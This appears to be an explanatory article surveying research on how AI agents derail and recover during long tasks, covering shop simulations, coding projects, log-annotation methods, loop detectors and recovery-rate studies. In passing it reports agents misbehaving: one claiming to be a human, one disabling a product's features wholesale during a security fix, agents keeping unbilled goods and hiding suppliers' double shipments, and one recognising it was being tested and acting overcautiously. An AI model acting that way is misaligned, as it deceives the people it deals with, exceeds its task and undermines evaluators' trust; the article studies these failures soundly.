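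Gradual fading is harder to classify because it may not come from a single false belief or start at a particular step. Inactivity isn't always a mistake, because a well-stocked shop can earn money without any action from the agent. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, at the top of the table, was idle for most of its worst month and still earned more than any other combination, with almost all of its 50 product slots full. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more in the harness where it did less.

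Still, neglect does harm in this simulation, because listings lose visibility as they age and demand shifts with the seasons. The people acted in every window and earned several times as much as the agents. Shi and colleagues say only that fading may contribute to the gap. That caution seems right, because their comparison can't separate the effect of fading from the effect of poor product choices.

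Two other runs suggest why some quiet derailments end and others don't. On Day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the final day as Day 285 and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days left. It corrected itself only after Day 285 had passed and the shop was still open. In the other run, Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. In the simulation, each product has its own demand, so every removal lost sales. The agent cut its range from 47 products on Day 54 to three on Day 322.

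The first belief implied a prediction that was bound to fail on a particular date. The second was never tested this way, because sales fell slowly and the decline could look like a reason to remove more weak products. If this is typical, the time an agent spends derailed depends heavily on how soon it encounters evidence that it is wrong, and a recovery rate measured in one environment will not apply to another.

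Agents could also become active again. After months of low activity, Kimi K2.6 in Hermes acted in 78% and 74% of its windows in the last two months of the year. These are averages over three runs, and they don't show what prompted the change or whether the renewed activity helped. Agents could notice and respond to problems, too. When a bad review lowered its shop's rating to three stars, one Qwen3.7-Max agent repriced 40 products to win sales and rebuild the rating.

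### Shops with real customers

Agents have also run real shops, where they interact with people. Anthropic set one up in its San Francisco lunchroom, run by a modified Claude named Claudius. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. For a while, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase of Project Vend went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The improvement could have come from fewer errors, better recovery or more help, and the results don't show which.

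Spontaneous and assisted recovery are also harder to tell apart in a real shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical machines whose agents take customer requests over Slack and can pay the company to help with ordering and restocking. An agent that asks for help on its own initiative is using a tool it has, but a remark from the person restocking the machine that the prices look wrong is closer to a hint.

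### Why software projects go better

Long software projects are the strongest evidence that length alone does not make agents fail. *Business Arena* (2026) says that coding benchmarks such as SWE-Marathon, in which agents navigate an entire code repository and work through failing tests, confirm that leading models can stay coherent for a long time. It adds that these tasks have a correct answer and that the environment doesn't change while the agent looks for it.

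Both conditions help an agent recover. A failing test contradicts a false belief about the code soon after the agent acts on that belief, and does so again every time the agent runs the test. The agent with the vending machine had to think of checking the storage again, and the agent with three products left never got an error message. This may be one reason why, in the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, agents followed a wrong step with a correct one more often in software engineering than in computer use.

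A repository also gives an agent time to fix its mistakes. Bad code usually does no harm until someone runs it, and programmers can restore old versions. In the three-state model, tests raise the chance *r* of recovering, while this extra time and the ability to restore old versions lower *b*. A finished project is therefore evidence about an agent together with its tests, and the same agent might do much worse without them.

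Tests protect only the behavior they check. Willison (2026) relays an account from a developer named Jacob, whose team lets agents build a game with very little supervision and credits Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with making that possible. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review, everything stopped working because the agent had gone through the whole product and disabled the insecure features to secure them.

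Checking that the game still ran would have exposed the problem at once, but a test for the security holes would have passed. The agent had marked each disabled feature to turn back on after the fixes, so it may have been partway through a sensible plan. People noticed the problem first, so it is hard to say whether the agent would have finished the job unprompted.

This kind of supervision makes finished projects hard to interpret. If one engineer steps in a few times during a project that lasts several days, the result may depend heavily on those interventions. Readers would need to know when people intervened, and what state the work was in at the time, to credit the agent with recovering by itself.

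### What a bank balance leaves out

Ranking runs by final balance has a similar problem, because the order sometimes has little to do with coherence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst result in the first Vending-Bench was $476, the same amount that the agent in the FBI run listed as its remaining funds. That is more than the average for four of the other eight models, including GPT-4o, which sold 258 items per run and ended with $335. The agent in the FBI run kept its money despite its meltdown because it stopped using tools, which stopped the simulation's clock.

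An agent can also end with a low balance without ever derailing. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. 新智元 reports that the model recognised the test and remembered details of the paper that describes it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected, more or less correctly, that the businesses it traded with were fake. It also placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs says excessive caution explained only part of the result. A year of mediocre bargaining may produce the same balance as a good year interrupted by two months of lost progress.

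An agent can sometimes even make more money by leaving an error alone. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of not telling suppliers when they shipped an order twice, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that no one had charged it for. An agent that reported such mistakes and paid for the goods or returned them would probably have finished the year with less money.

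## How can derailment and recovery be read from a log?

The log of a run can usually show when an agent went wrong and whether it recovered, which a final balance can't. But someone must first decide what to mark in the log, and two reasonable sets of rules for marking can give the same run very different recovery shares.

### What to mark

Duan and colleagues recorded four things about each error in ReInBench. The table applies their rules to the flight search on Delta's website. The wording of the criterion in the third row is a guess based on the step they chose as the recovery.

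| Label | Rule | Delta search |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first step at which the error occurs | Step 3, when the agent selects the address bar |
| Recognition | The first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or makes a targeted correction, if there is one | Step 5 |
| Recovery criterion | An observable state showing that the error, or the obstruction it caused, is gone | Delta's site is open again, ready for the query |
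| Recovery step | The first step at which the observed state meets the criterion | Step 8 |

By these labels, the agent took five steps to recover, two before it noticed the error and three after. A stricter criterion, such as "SEA" appearing in the departure field, would probably increase the measured recovery time. Writing the criterion down before looking for the recovery step is safest, because annotators may otherwise choose whatever moment looks like a recovery to them.

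Annotators also need a rule for counting relapses. Duan and colleagues start a new event when an error returns after a verified recovery, but they keep repeated failed attempts at a fix within one event. Suppose an agent types into the wrong field three times, correcting itself the first two times but not the third. Under their rule, this is three errors with two recoveries, a recovery share of 67%. An annotator who treated the whole episode as one derailment would record a share of zero. Their rule gives an agent that recovers and then relapses a higher share than one that never recovers from its first error. One remedy would be to count a recovery only if it lasts for a stated number of steps, and to report relapses separately.

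The recovery share also depends on what counts as one error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) groups all wrong steps that conflict with the same fact or instruction into one error. In one of its customer service runs, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight of a reservation, although the airline required the same cabin on every flight. The agent made the offer at step 25, tried to carry it out at step 27, and tried again with a different gift card at step 31. The system, which uses a language model to label errors, counts these three steps as one error. Across the run, it found 15 wrong steps and grouped them into nine errors, of which the agent resolved six. The recovery share is therefore 67% by error and 53% by step.

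A more basic limit is that logs record what the agent observed, which may leave out the part of the state that is still wrong. *Lost in Recovery* gives the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. Its recovery test replays later actions to expose such differences and also requires the screen to match. But a replay needs a working copy of the environment in which the same actions reliably have the same results. Someone with only the log has to choose a recovery criterion that can be confirmed from it.

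Duan and colleagues' web logs contain no screenshots or complete copies of the pages, so they needed later feedback or details of the selected element to confirm any criterion about the state of a page. Some agents may have recovered without leaving such evidence, which could partly explain why the recovery share was lower on web tasks than on desktop tasks.

### How well do annotators agree?

Duan and colleagues had two models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, mark errors independently under the same guidelines. Rule-based checks then screened for problems such as impossible step numbers or events in the wrong order, and a language model reviewed the evidence. Finally, three researchers checked every annotation without seeing each other's judgments. Where the two models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and relabelled it together until they reached a consensus.

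The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have drawn them towards the same answers, and Duan and colleagues don't report how often the three agreed before discussion. Errors that both models missed are a bigger concern, because the full rereading happened only after a disagreement or when a reviewer found something ambiguous. When an agent corrects an error, the correction in the log points back to it, but an error the agent never notices leaves no such clue. If the models missed more of the unnoticed errors than the corrected ones, the reported recovery share is too high.

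Qi and colleagues measured agreement between annotators. Three computer science students read 50 failed runs, 1,373 steps in all, and had to cite evidence for every error they marked. Their agreement on whether a step contained an error was 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

The students then decided whether the agent had repaired each error, kept relying on it, or never used it again. In one example of the last kind, an agent miscounted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count. Kappa for this decision was only 0.378, even though "repaired" required a specific later step that replaced the mistake. Qi and colleagues say they kept a label only if all three students agreed, yet all 331 errors in this part of the study have a label, which is hard to reconcile with such a low kappa.

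People also find it hard to judge whether an agent has restored a screen. For *Lost in Recovery*, 12 people compared recovered states with their targets and agreed 82% of the time. Kappa was 0.45, which implies that they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance.

Derailment and recovery are harder to read from the logs of long runs. Qi and colleagues asked three annotators to find the step that caused the failure in each of 110 coding runs, and in 24 runs no two annotators chose the same step. On the other 86 runs, which averaged 120 steps, Qi and colleagues' system found the exact step 24% of the time. Models given only the run and a question found it at most 17% of the time. The annotators had the advantage of seeing which tests had failed.

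*SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines failed runs of search agents, allows for uncertain onsets by marking a range of acceptable steps around the most likely one. A range for the onset gives a range for the recovery time. If the Delta error could have begun at step 3 or step 4, the agent took four or five steps to recover. When an error involves a misleading search result, *SearchAuditor* places the onset at the search if the query was wrong, and otherwise at the first decision in which the agent misread or misused the result.

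### Detecting meltdown from tool use

Reading runs by hand is too slow for a study with thousands of them. The Meltdown Onset Point, proposed by Khanal and colleagues, needs only the names of the tools the agent called. It measures how varied the recent calls are, using *entropy*:

*H*(*t*) = −Σᵢ *p*ₜ(*i*) log₂ *p*ₜ(*i*)

Here *p*ₜ(*i*) is the share of the latest *w* calls that went to tool *i*. If every call went to the same tool, *H* is 0. If five calls went to five different tools, *H* is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The detector marks the first step at which

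*H*(*t*) > *θ* and *H*(*t*) − *H*(*t* − *w*) > *δ*

Khanal and colleagues used a window of five calls, with *θ* = 1.711 bits and *δ* = 0. They intended the second condition to require a spike in entropy, but with *δ* at zero any increase satisfies it.

Five calls can produce only seven different values of *H*. The highest value with three tools is 1.52, and every combination with four tools gives 1.92. The first threshold therefore means that the agent used at least four different tools in its last five calls. (The printed formula has a window of six calls but divides by five. Six calls would also need four different tools to pass.)

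Two invented runs show what this rule catches. In each, the agent has made eleven calls.

| | Looping agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls 1 to 8 | Reads the same unchanged file each time | Reads eight different files |
| Calls 9 to 11 | Reads the same file again | Lists a directory, runs the tests, searches the web |
| *H* at call 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *H* at call 11 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Meltdown detected? | No | Yes, at call 11 |

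The exploring agent's last five calls are two reads and one call to each of three other tools, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The detector reports a meltdown, although the agent is behaving like a programmer who has just joined a project. The looping agent has plainly derailed, but its entropy stays at zero.

The harness that Khanal and colleagues used would have stopped the looping agent, because it ends a run when the same call with the same arguments appears three times in six steps. This saves money, but it also means the log can't show whether the agent would have escaped. An agent that changed its arguments slightly each time could keep looping, and its entropy would still be zero.

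Among the ten openly available models in the study, DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate on tasks that would take a person at least two hours, at 19% of runs, followed by MiniMax M2.5 at 13%. These two models also did best on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to strong models trying ambitious plans, which sometimes end in repeated calls to the same tool with small changes. But repeated calls to a single tool lower the entropy, so they could not trigger the detector. It seems more likely that strong models use a wider range of tools on long tasks.

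Comparing the detector's results with meltdowns that people identified would help settle this. Khanal and colleagues planned to label 50 runs by hand, but their table of detection accuracy is blank. They set the detector's thresholds from 1,590 runs on short tasks. The 19% measures how often tool use became more varied, and without the comparison it is unclear how many of those runs broke down.

The Meltdown Onset Point also marks only the start of a meltdown. A later fall in entropy is not enough to show that the meltdown has ended, because entropy would also fall if the agent had started repeating a single call.

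### Detecting exact repeats

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that compares whole calls and their results. A step is a repeat if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same observation. The agent leaves the loop at the first later step that is not a repeat and contains a different call. A program can find both the repeat and the exit in the log. This rule flags the looping agent in the table at its second call.

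It could also detect the exit from a loop in Duan and colleagues' hypothetical case, where an agent keeps switching between two product pages. As long as the pages stayed the same, each return visit would be a repeat, and selecting the qualifying product would mark the exit even if the agent never acknowledged the loop.

An agent that leaves a loop has not always recovered, because it may try something new that is equally useless and then start another loop. Repeats can be harmless, such as when an agent rereads a file that has dropped out of its context. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks that require long sequences of tool calls, using a harness that summarised older history. The model failed in 48% of the runs that contained a repeat and 12% of those that did not. A repeat is therefore a warning sign, although about half of the runs with one still succeeded.

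The detector would miss a loop if the results changed trivially, for example because each page displayed the current time. It would also miss a loop with no tool calls. Neither detector would have had any tool calls to check while the o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench spent about 1,300 messages announcing the next day.

### Measuring partial recovery

An agent that repairs half of the damage counts as unrecovered under a strict criterion and may count as recovered under a loose one. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose a graded measure, the share of the distance from a reference state that the agent has regained:

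*R*ₖ = max(0, 1 − *d*(*s*ₖ, *s*_ref) / (*d*(*s*_drift, *s*_ref) + *ε*))

*s*_ref is the reference state, *s*_drift is the state after things have gone wrong, and *s*ₖ is the state after *k* correction attempts. The distance *d* is the fraction of features on a checklist that differ between two states, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *R* is close to 1 after a full return to the reference state and 0 if nothing has improved.

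Perrier and Bennett designed this metric to test whether an agent regains its assigned identity, such as its role or a rule it must follow, after outside corrections. It can also describe spontaneous recovery if *k* counts the agent's own steps.

For the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner", the checklist might have four items: the account has its proper name, the agent has correctly identified Alex, Alex has received the question, and nobody else has received it by mistake. While the agent waits, all four are wrong and the distance is 1. If it found the real Alex at turn 40 and asked again, two would be right and *R* would be 0.5. Restoring the account's name would raise *R* to 0.75, which is the maximum if the agent cannot take back the stray message.

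These numbers depend heavily on the checklist. Without the stray message, the score at turn 40 would be 0.67. The formula gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that makes matters worse. It also penalises an agent for reaching the goal by a valid route that leads away from the reference state. An earlier version in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) also measures the speed and stability of the return, which would help reveal relapses that a single value of *R* can't show.

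### When the scoring rule hides recovery

Some benchmarks avoid annotation by comparing each of the agent's calls with a reference solution. This method hid any recovery that occurred in the study by Noorain and colleagues, who found no correct call directly after any of 580 wrong ones.

In their tasks, each tool took a whole number, multiplied it by *a*, added *b*, and returned the remainder after dividing by *M*. The constants *a* and *b* differed between tools, and the agent never saw them. Whether the current number was even or odd determined which tool came next.

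Suppose the agent should use tool A when the current number is even and tool B when it is odd. Tool A multiplies the number by 3 and adds 5, and tool B multiplies it by 7 and adds 2. The starting number is 12, and *M* is large enough to ignore.

| | Reference solution | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First call | A(12) = 41 | B(12) = 86 |
| Second call | B(41) = 289 | A(86) = 263 |
| Third call | B(289) | B(263) |

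The agent makes one mistake, choosing tool B for an even number. Its next two calls follow the rule, but exact matching marks both as wrong because the numbers differ from the reference. To get a correct mark on the second call, the agent would have to enter 41, a number it has never seen and can't calculate without knowing that tool A multiplies by 3 and adds 5. Going back to run A(12) on the second call wouldn't help either, because the agent would then stay one step behind the reference.

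An agent could match the reference again only by coincidence, and Noorain and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 1 in 100,000 per opportunity. Over 580 opportunities, the expected number of returns was 0.0058, so observing none is almost no evidence about whether these models can correct themselves.

The same rule fixed a second quantity, the *severity* of an error, which is the proportion by which an agent's chance of making a correct call falls after a mistake. None of the 869 calls that agents made after going off the reference path was correct, so severity was exactly 1. When Noorain and colleagues fitted their statistical model anyway, it estimated severity at 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for another. The software gave no warning because its standard checks test whether the calculation ran properly, not whether the data contain the information needed to estimate severity.

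With severity at 1 and recovery at 0, the chance that an agent is still on the reference path is the product of its chances of getting each earlier step right. This is the *p*ᴺ calculation again, with a separate *p* for each step. Because the scoring rule assumes that agents never recover, the data will appear to confirm that they don't.

Noorain and colleagues propose *conditional-on-state scoring* as a remedy, which would mark both A(86) and B(263) as correct because each follows from the number the agent actually holds. They rescored their saved responses without making further model calls. Calls made before any error scored the same under both rules, as they should, with 65.8% correct.

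| | Severity, exact matching | Severity, conditional scoring | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3.1-8b-instant | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.021 to 0.268 |
| allam-2-7b | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.066 to 0.503 |

An earlier mistake made these agents worse at choosing the next call by about 15% and 32%, whereas exact matching had implied 100%. The intervals around these estimates are wide. The agents only had to copy a number and check whether it was even, so the effect could be larger in harder tasks.

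These figures don't measure recovery. The agent in the example continues from 86 without further mistakes but will finish with the wrong answer, so it isn't making valid progress. Conditional scoring shows that it can still follow the rule. Testing whether it can recover would require a task that lets it discover the mistake and go back, and a criterion that credits it for doing so.

Conditional scoring makes agents harder to compare. Exact matching scores every agent against the same list of correct calls, but under conditional scoring, an agent that gets the first call wrong is scored against different numbers from then on. Noorain and colleagues report both scores and keep exact matching as the main one.

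They argue that the problem affects any benchmark with a fixed reference whose values the agent can't reconstruct. Recovery is easier in many real tasks, since an agent that opens the wrong file can usually still open the right one. But even there, strict step-by-step matching would penalize recovery. An error-free run of the Delta search would not need to reopen the site, so the step at which the agent recovered would count as another mistake.

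Noorain and colleagues had tested their analysis in advance on six simulated agents whose behaviour they knew, and got the right answers. The simulated agents could recover because the program let them read the correct value directly, which no real model could do. A more revealing test would be to write a run by hand in which the agent recovers using only information it has seen, then check whether the recovery earns any credit under the scoring rule.

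## How often do agents recover unaided?

Published figures for how often agents recover from errors without help range from zero to 95%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and which runs they looked at. Duan and colleagues made the most direct count. They marked errors in ordinary runs, whether or not the run succeeded, and found that agents recovered from about half of the errors.

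### Recovery in ordinary runs

On desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. On web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201, or 32.8%. The last column of the table gives the average number of errors per run that agents did not recover from.

| | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Recovery share | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
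| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery share, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors uncorrected because it made fewer in total. An agent could also raise its recovery share by making more errors that are easy to fix.

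The desktop models might also have made their errors on different tasks. On tasks where all three made at least one error, the shares were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The gap between the two Claude models barely changes, but Kimi K2.5's share drops by eight points, which suggests that many of its recoveries were on tasks where at least one other model made no errors.

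The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, only one model did so on 52.9%, and all three did on 7.8%. Each model attempted each task once, so some of this variation is probably luck.

The web runs used a different model and harness, and their logs made recoveries harder to confirm, so the table doesn't establish that agents recover less easily on the web. None of the four models is current, so the figures may also understate what agents can do now.

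### Most recoveries are quick

The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but correction times varied more. Among desktop recoveries in which the agent visibly recognised its error, 73.3% came within two steps of that recognition. The slowest recovery took 78 steps on a desktop task and 48 on a web task.

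These medians leave out every error that the agent never fixed. Agents eventually fixed 54.8% of desktop errors, so a median of two steps means only that they fixed at least half of those, or about 27% of all desktop errors, within two steps. It takes 601 of the 659 recoveries, including slow ones, to cover half of all desktop errors. On web tasks, agents fixed fewer than half of the errors, so even counting every recovery would not cover half.

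Duan and colleagues count censored errors as unrecovered, so the recovery share would probably be higher if the runs had lasted longer.

### Does recovery lead to success?

Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. The partly recovered runs may have involved harder tasks, which could hide any benefit of partial recovery. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly recovered, while the group with no recoveries includes runs with a single error.

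The difference between 60.0% and 20.6% also doesn't measure how much recovery improves an agent's chances of finishing, because agents are more likely both to fix an error and to finish on easy tasks.

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent solves the task after its first mistake, which happened in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. They define a mistake as a decision that changes something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from a solution. They released 1,423 of their runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE, in which human annotators marked each first mistake.

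The 30.5% combines two very different results. When agents made a mistake, they still solved 72% of software engineering tasks but only 19% of command-line terminal tasks, which Rahman and colleagues call "computer use". About three-quarters of the runs with mistakes were terminal runs. With equal numbers of both kinds of run, the combined figure would have been about 45%.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes, but tests could catch the ones they missed. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback on whether they had fixed it.

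Alternatively, many of the software engineering mistakes may have done little harm. The published proportions imply that agents solved about 77% of software engineering tasks when they made no marked mistake, only slightly more than the 72% they solved when they made one. On terminal tasks, the figures were about 51% and 19%, respectively. Quick repairs would produce the same pattern in software engineering as harmless mistakes, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

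Within each kind of task, agents succeeded about as often whether or not they noticed their mistake. In software engineering, they solved 76% of tasks in both cases. On terminal tasks, they solved 18% when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Agents noticed more often on terminal tasks, where they rarely succeeded, so combining all the runs makes noticing seem harmful. A language model judged whether agents had noticed. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery findings as directional because the samples are fairly small.

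The 30.5% also excludes 588 failed runs in which annotators found no single decisive mistake. In some of these runs, the agent may have gone wrong gradually, and in others it may have lacked the skill to do the task. Counting all 588 as derailments without recovery would lower the figure to about 20%.

### A stricter count

Li and Cai (2026) report a lower estimate in *ReflectPO*, where they measured recovery before proposing a way to train for it. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks. BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn tests whether an agent can call the right functions over several user requests, and τ²-Bench has it serve simulated customers under a company's rules. The agent recovered from 19.18% of its wrong steps on BFCL-v3 and 17.48% on τ²-Bench, or 18.74% overall.

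Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged each run. Its instructions were to be conservative and to count an error as corrected only if the agent acted to fix it and the log showed that the error or its effects were gone. An agent that happened to leave a loop without addressing it would get no credit.

Excluding the 172 recoveries that had no visible moment of recognition would lower Duan and colleagues' recovery share across desktop and web tasks from 51.7% to 39.4%, closing a little over a third of the gap between the two studies. Qwen3-8B's size and Li and Cai's choice to count by step rather than by error may each explain some of the rest.

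Counting whole runs gives different results again. Qwen3-8B corrected almost the same share of wrong steps on BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench, but it corrected every error in 17.95% of the BFCL-v3 runs that contained errors and in only 3.37% of those on τ²-Bench. On τ²-Bench, 28.74% of its steps were wrong, compared with 16.27% on BFCL-v3, so it generally had more errors to correct. An agent with a 17.5% chance of correcting each wrong step, independently of the others, has only a 3% chance of correcting both errors in a run with two.

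### Failed commands and hidden mistakes

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports the highest figures. The company, which offers training data and test environments to AI developers, used a language model to identify and classify about 4,000 errors in 1,805 coding runs by eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from 87.0% of its errors, the highest share, and Nemotron 3 Nano from 70.2%.

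Many of these errors were easy to see. Errors in calling command-line programs were the largest category, at 37%, and agents recovered from 85% of them. When an agent lacked permission to run a file, it recovered 96% of the time, typically by adding the permission. In such cases, the problem is clear from the error message, a standard fix exists, and the failed command has usually changed nothing.

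Agents recovered from only 35% of network errors, and from 16% of the 38 cases in which the system could not find another machine's address. These low rates may reflect the test environment more than the agents, since an agent usually can't repair a missing server even when it can see the error.

An agent can also go wrong without getting an error message. For example, it may misunderstand the request and write a program that runs perfectly but does the wrong thing. Each later step can make the misunderstanding harder to undo. Agents are also less likely to notice errors that come without a message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately made tools fail. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

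Snorkel AI's averages suggest that its list of errors leaves out some causes of failure. Failed runs averaged 2.71 errors, and agents did not recover from 26.5% of them, or about 0.72 per run. At least 28% of failed runs therefore had no unrecovered error on the list.

The overall share of errors an agent recovers from can depend heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose an agent recovers from 85% of failed commands and 20% of hidden wrong decisions. If 90% of its errors are failed commands and the rest are hidden wrong decisions, it recovers from 78.5% of errors overall. If only 10% are failed commands, it recovers from 26.5%, even though its recovery rate for each kind of error is unchanged.

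### Choosing runs by how they ended

Snorkel AI also sorted its runs by outcome. Agents recovered from 95.0% of errors in runs that passed and 73.5% in runs that failed, and the company concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure. But an unrecovered error can cause a run to fail, so the two groups should differ somewhat regardless of the agents' skill.

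An invented example with rates close to those in ReInBench shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each of 1,000 runs contains one error, and the agent recovers in 550. It completes the task in 60% of the runs where it recovers and 20% of the others.

| Errors counted | Total | Recovered | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| Errors in successful runs | 420 | 330 | 79% |
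| Errors in failed runs | 580 | 220 | 38% |
| Errors still present when a run failed | 360 | 0 | 0% |

All four rows describe the same agent. Duan and colleagues found a similar difference in real runs, where agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones.

The bottom row resembles the study by Wang and colleagues of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. As noted earlier, none of the agents' 34 responses removed all of the wrong state. This method of selection nearly guarantees that the study would find no full repairs, except perhaps some that came too late. If an agent had fully repaired a fault in time, that fault would normally not have led to the failure. The run would then have either succeeded and been left out of the sample, or failed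 because of another fault, which Wang and colleagues would have recorded instead.

Agents did repair some errors in the same runs. Wang and colleagues compared 88 of their records with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake, and in 11 runs they placed that mistake later than the human labellers had. In most of those 11, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on regardless. Many of these failures were therefore detectable from information already in the log.

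We can't estimate from these seven runs how often agents use such evidence in general, because an agent that uses it well is more likely to succeed and drop out of the sample. Also, a language model made all the annotations, and Wang and colleagues had not yet had people check a subset of them.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, has a similar problem, because its figures come only from failed runs. Annotators worked backwards through 1,184 of these runs to find the "decisive error" that determined each failure, and the point after which the agent never got back on course. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7 and the point of no return by about step 12. Zhao and colleagues note that "unrecoverable" here means only that they saw no recovery. An agent still off course at step 12 of a new run may yet recover, and if it then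 succeeded, a sample of failed runs would leave it out.

### Comparing the estimates

| Study | What counts as an error | Which runs | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | A wrong state or stalled progress | Desktop and web runs, successful or not | Two language models, then three researchers | 54.8% recovered on desktop, 32.8% on web |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first decision that leads away from a solution | Mostly terminal and software engineering runs, successful or not | People marked the mistakes, and benchmark scores decided success | 30.5% of runs with a mistake solved the task |
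| Li and Cai | Every clearly wrong step | Runs by one small model, successful or not | A language model told to be conservative | 18.74% recovered |
| Snorkel AI | Often a visible problem, such as a failed command | Coding runs, sorted by outcome | A language model | 95.0% recovered in passed runs, 73.5% in failed ones |
| Wang and colleagues | The earliest fault that led to the failure | Failed multi-agent runs only | A language model | None of 34 responses removed the whole wrong state |

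Duan and colleagues included runs with every outcome and tested whether the agent fixed the particular error, so their figures are the best starting point for deciding whether to leave an agent alone after an error. The chance of unaided recovery is probably better than half after an ordinary failed command and lower after a wrong decision that nothing in the environment exposes. None of the five studies measured recovery from both kinds of error separately in the same runs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

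Most of this evidence also comes from runs much shorter than a simulated year of managing a shop. Rahman and colleagues' software engineering and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. An agent that works for thousands of steps has more time to recover from an early error, but the error can also spread further into its notes, files and later decisions.

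## Can agents recover from a bad state they are handed?

An ordinary log shows what one agent did about an error on one occasion. To find out whether the agent was lucky, or whether another would have done better, researchers need to put agents into the same bad state again. Takeover tests do this, and agents do badly on them. In the most thorough one, no agent completed more than about a quarter of the tasks it took over, even with three tries at each. By contrast, Duan and colleagues found that agents recover from about half of their errors in ordinary runs. Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose the bad states.

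### How a takeover test works

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. In one of their cases, an agent called EvoCUA-32B was ordering trophies for the award categories listed in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. A failure like this becomes a test in six steps:

1. Agents attempt tasks, and the researchers keep the runs that fail. Hu and colleagues ran six agents on long office tasks, which they made by chaining shorter tasks so that later work depended on earlier results. The test uses 619 failed runs on 100 tasks.
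2. The researchers locate the root cause, which is the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and that it made while the task was still solvable. Here it is the miscount. Software compared each run with a record of the correct values, and people checked the result.
3. Experts correct any unrelated mistakes that came before the root cause, so that the agent inherits only one.
4. Software replays the recorded actions up to a chosen *takeover depth*, the number of steps after the root cause. Hu and colleagues used depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and kept a state only if the replay matched the recording.
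5. An agent receives the task and the history as if the history were its own, with no warning that anything is wrong. It can then take up to 100 more steps.
6. A language model judges whether the agent's reasoning shows that it noticed a problem in the earlier work, and whether it completed every part of the task.

This produced 2,250 states. Hu and colleagues left out takeover points that came after the error had become explicit in the original run, so the test concentrates on errors that have not yet been plainly exposed. The median error took 17 steps to become explicit, and of the errors that did become explicit, 60% did so only at the last step.

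### An earlier test with another agent's mistakes

For *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Letta then handed the failed runs to five stronger models. On average, these models solved 26.3% of tasks from a fresh start and 11.2% from the state gpt-4o-mini had left behind.

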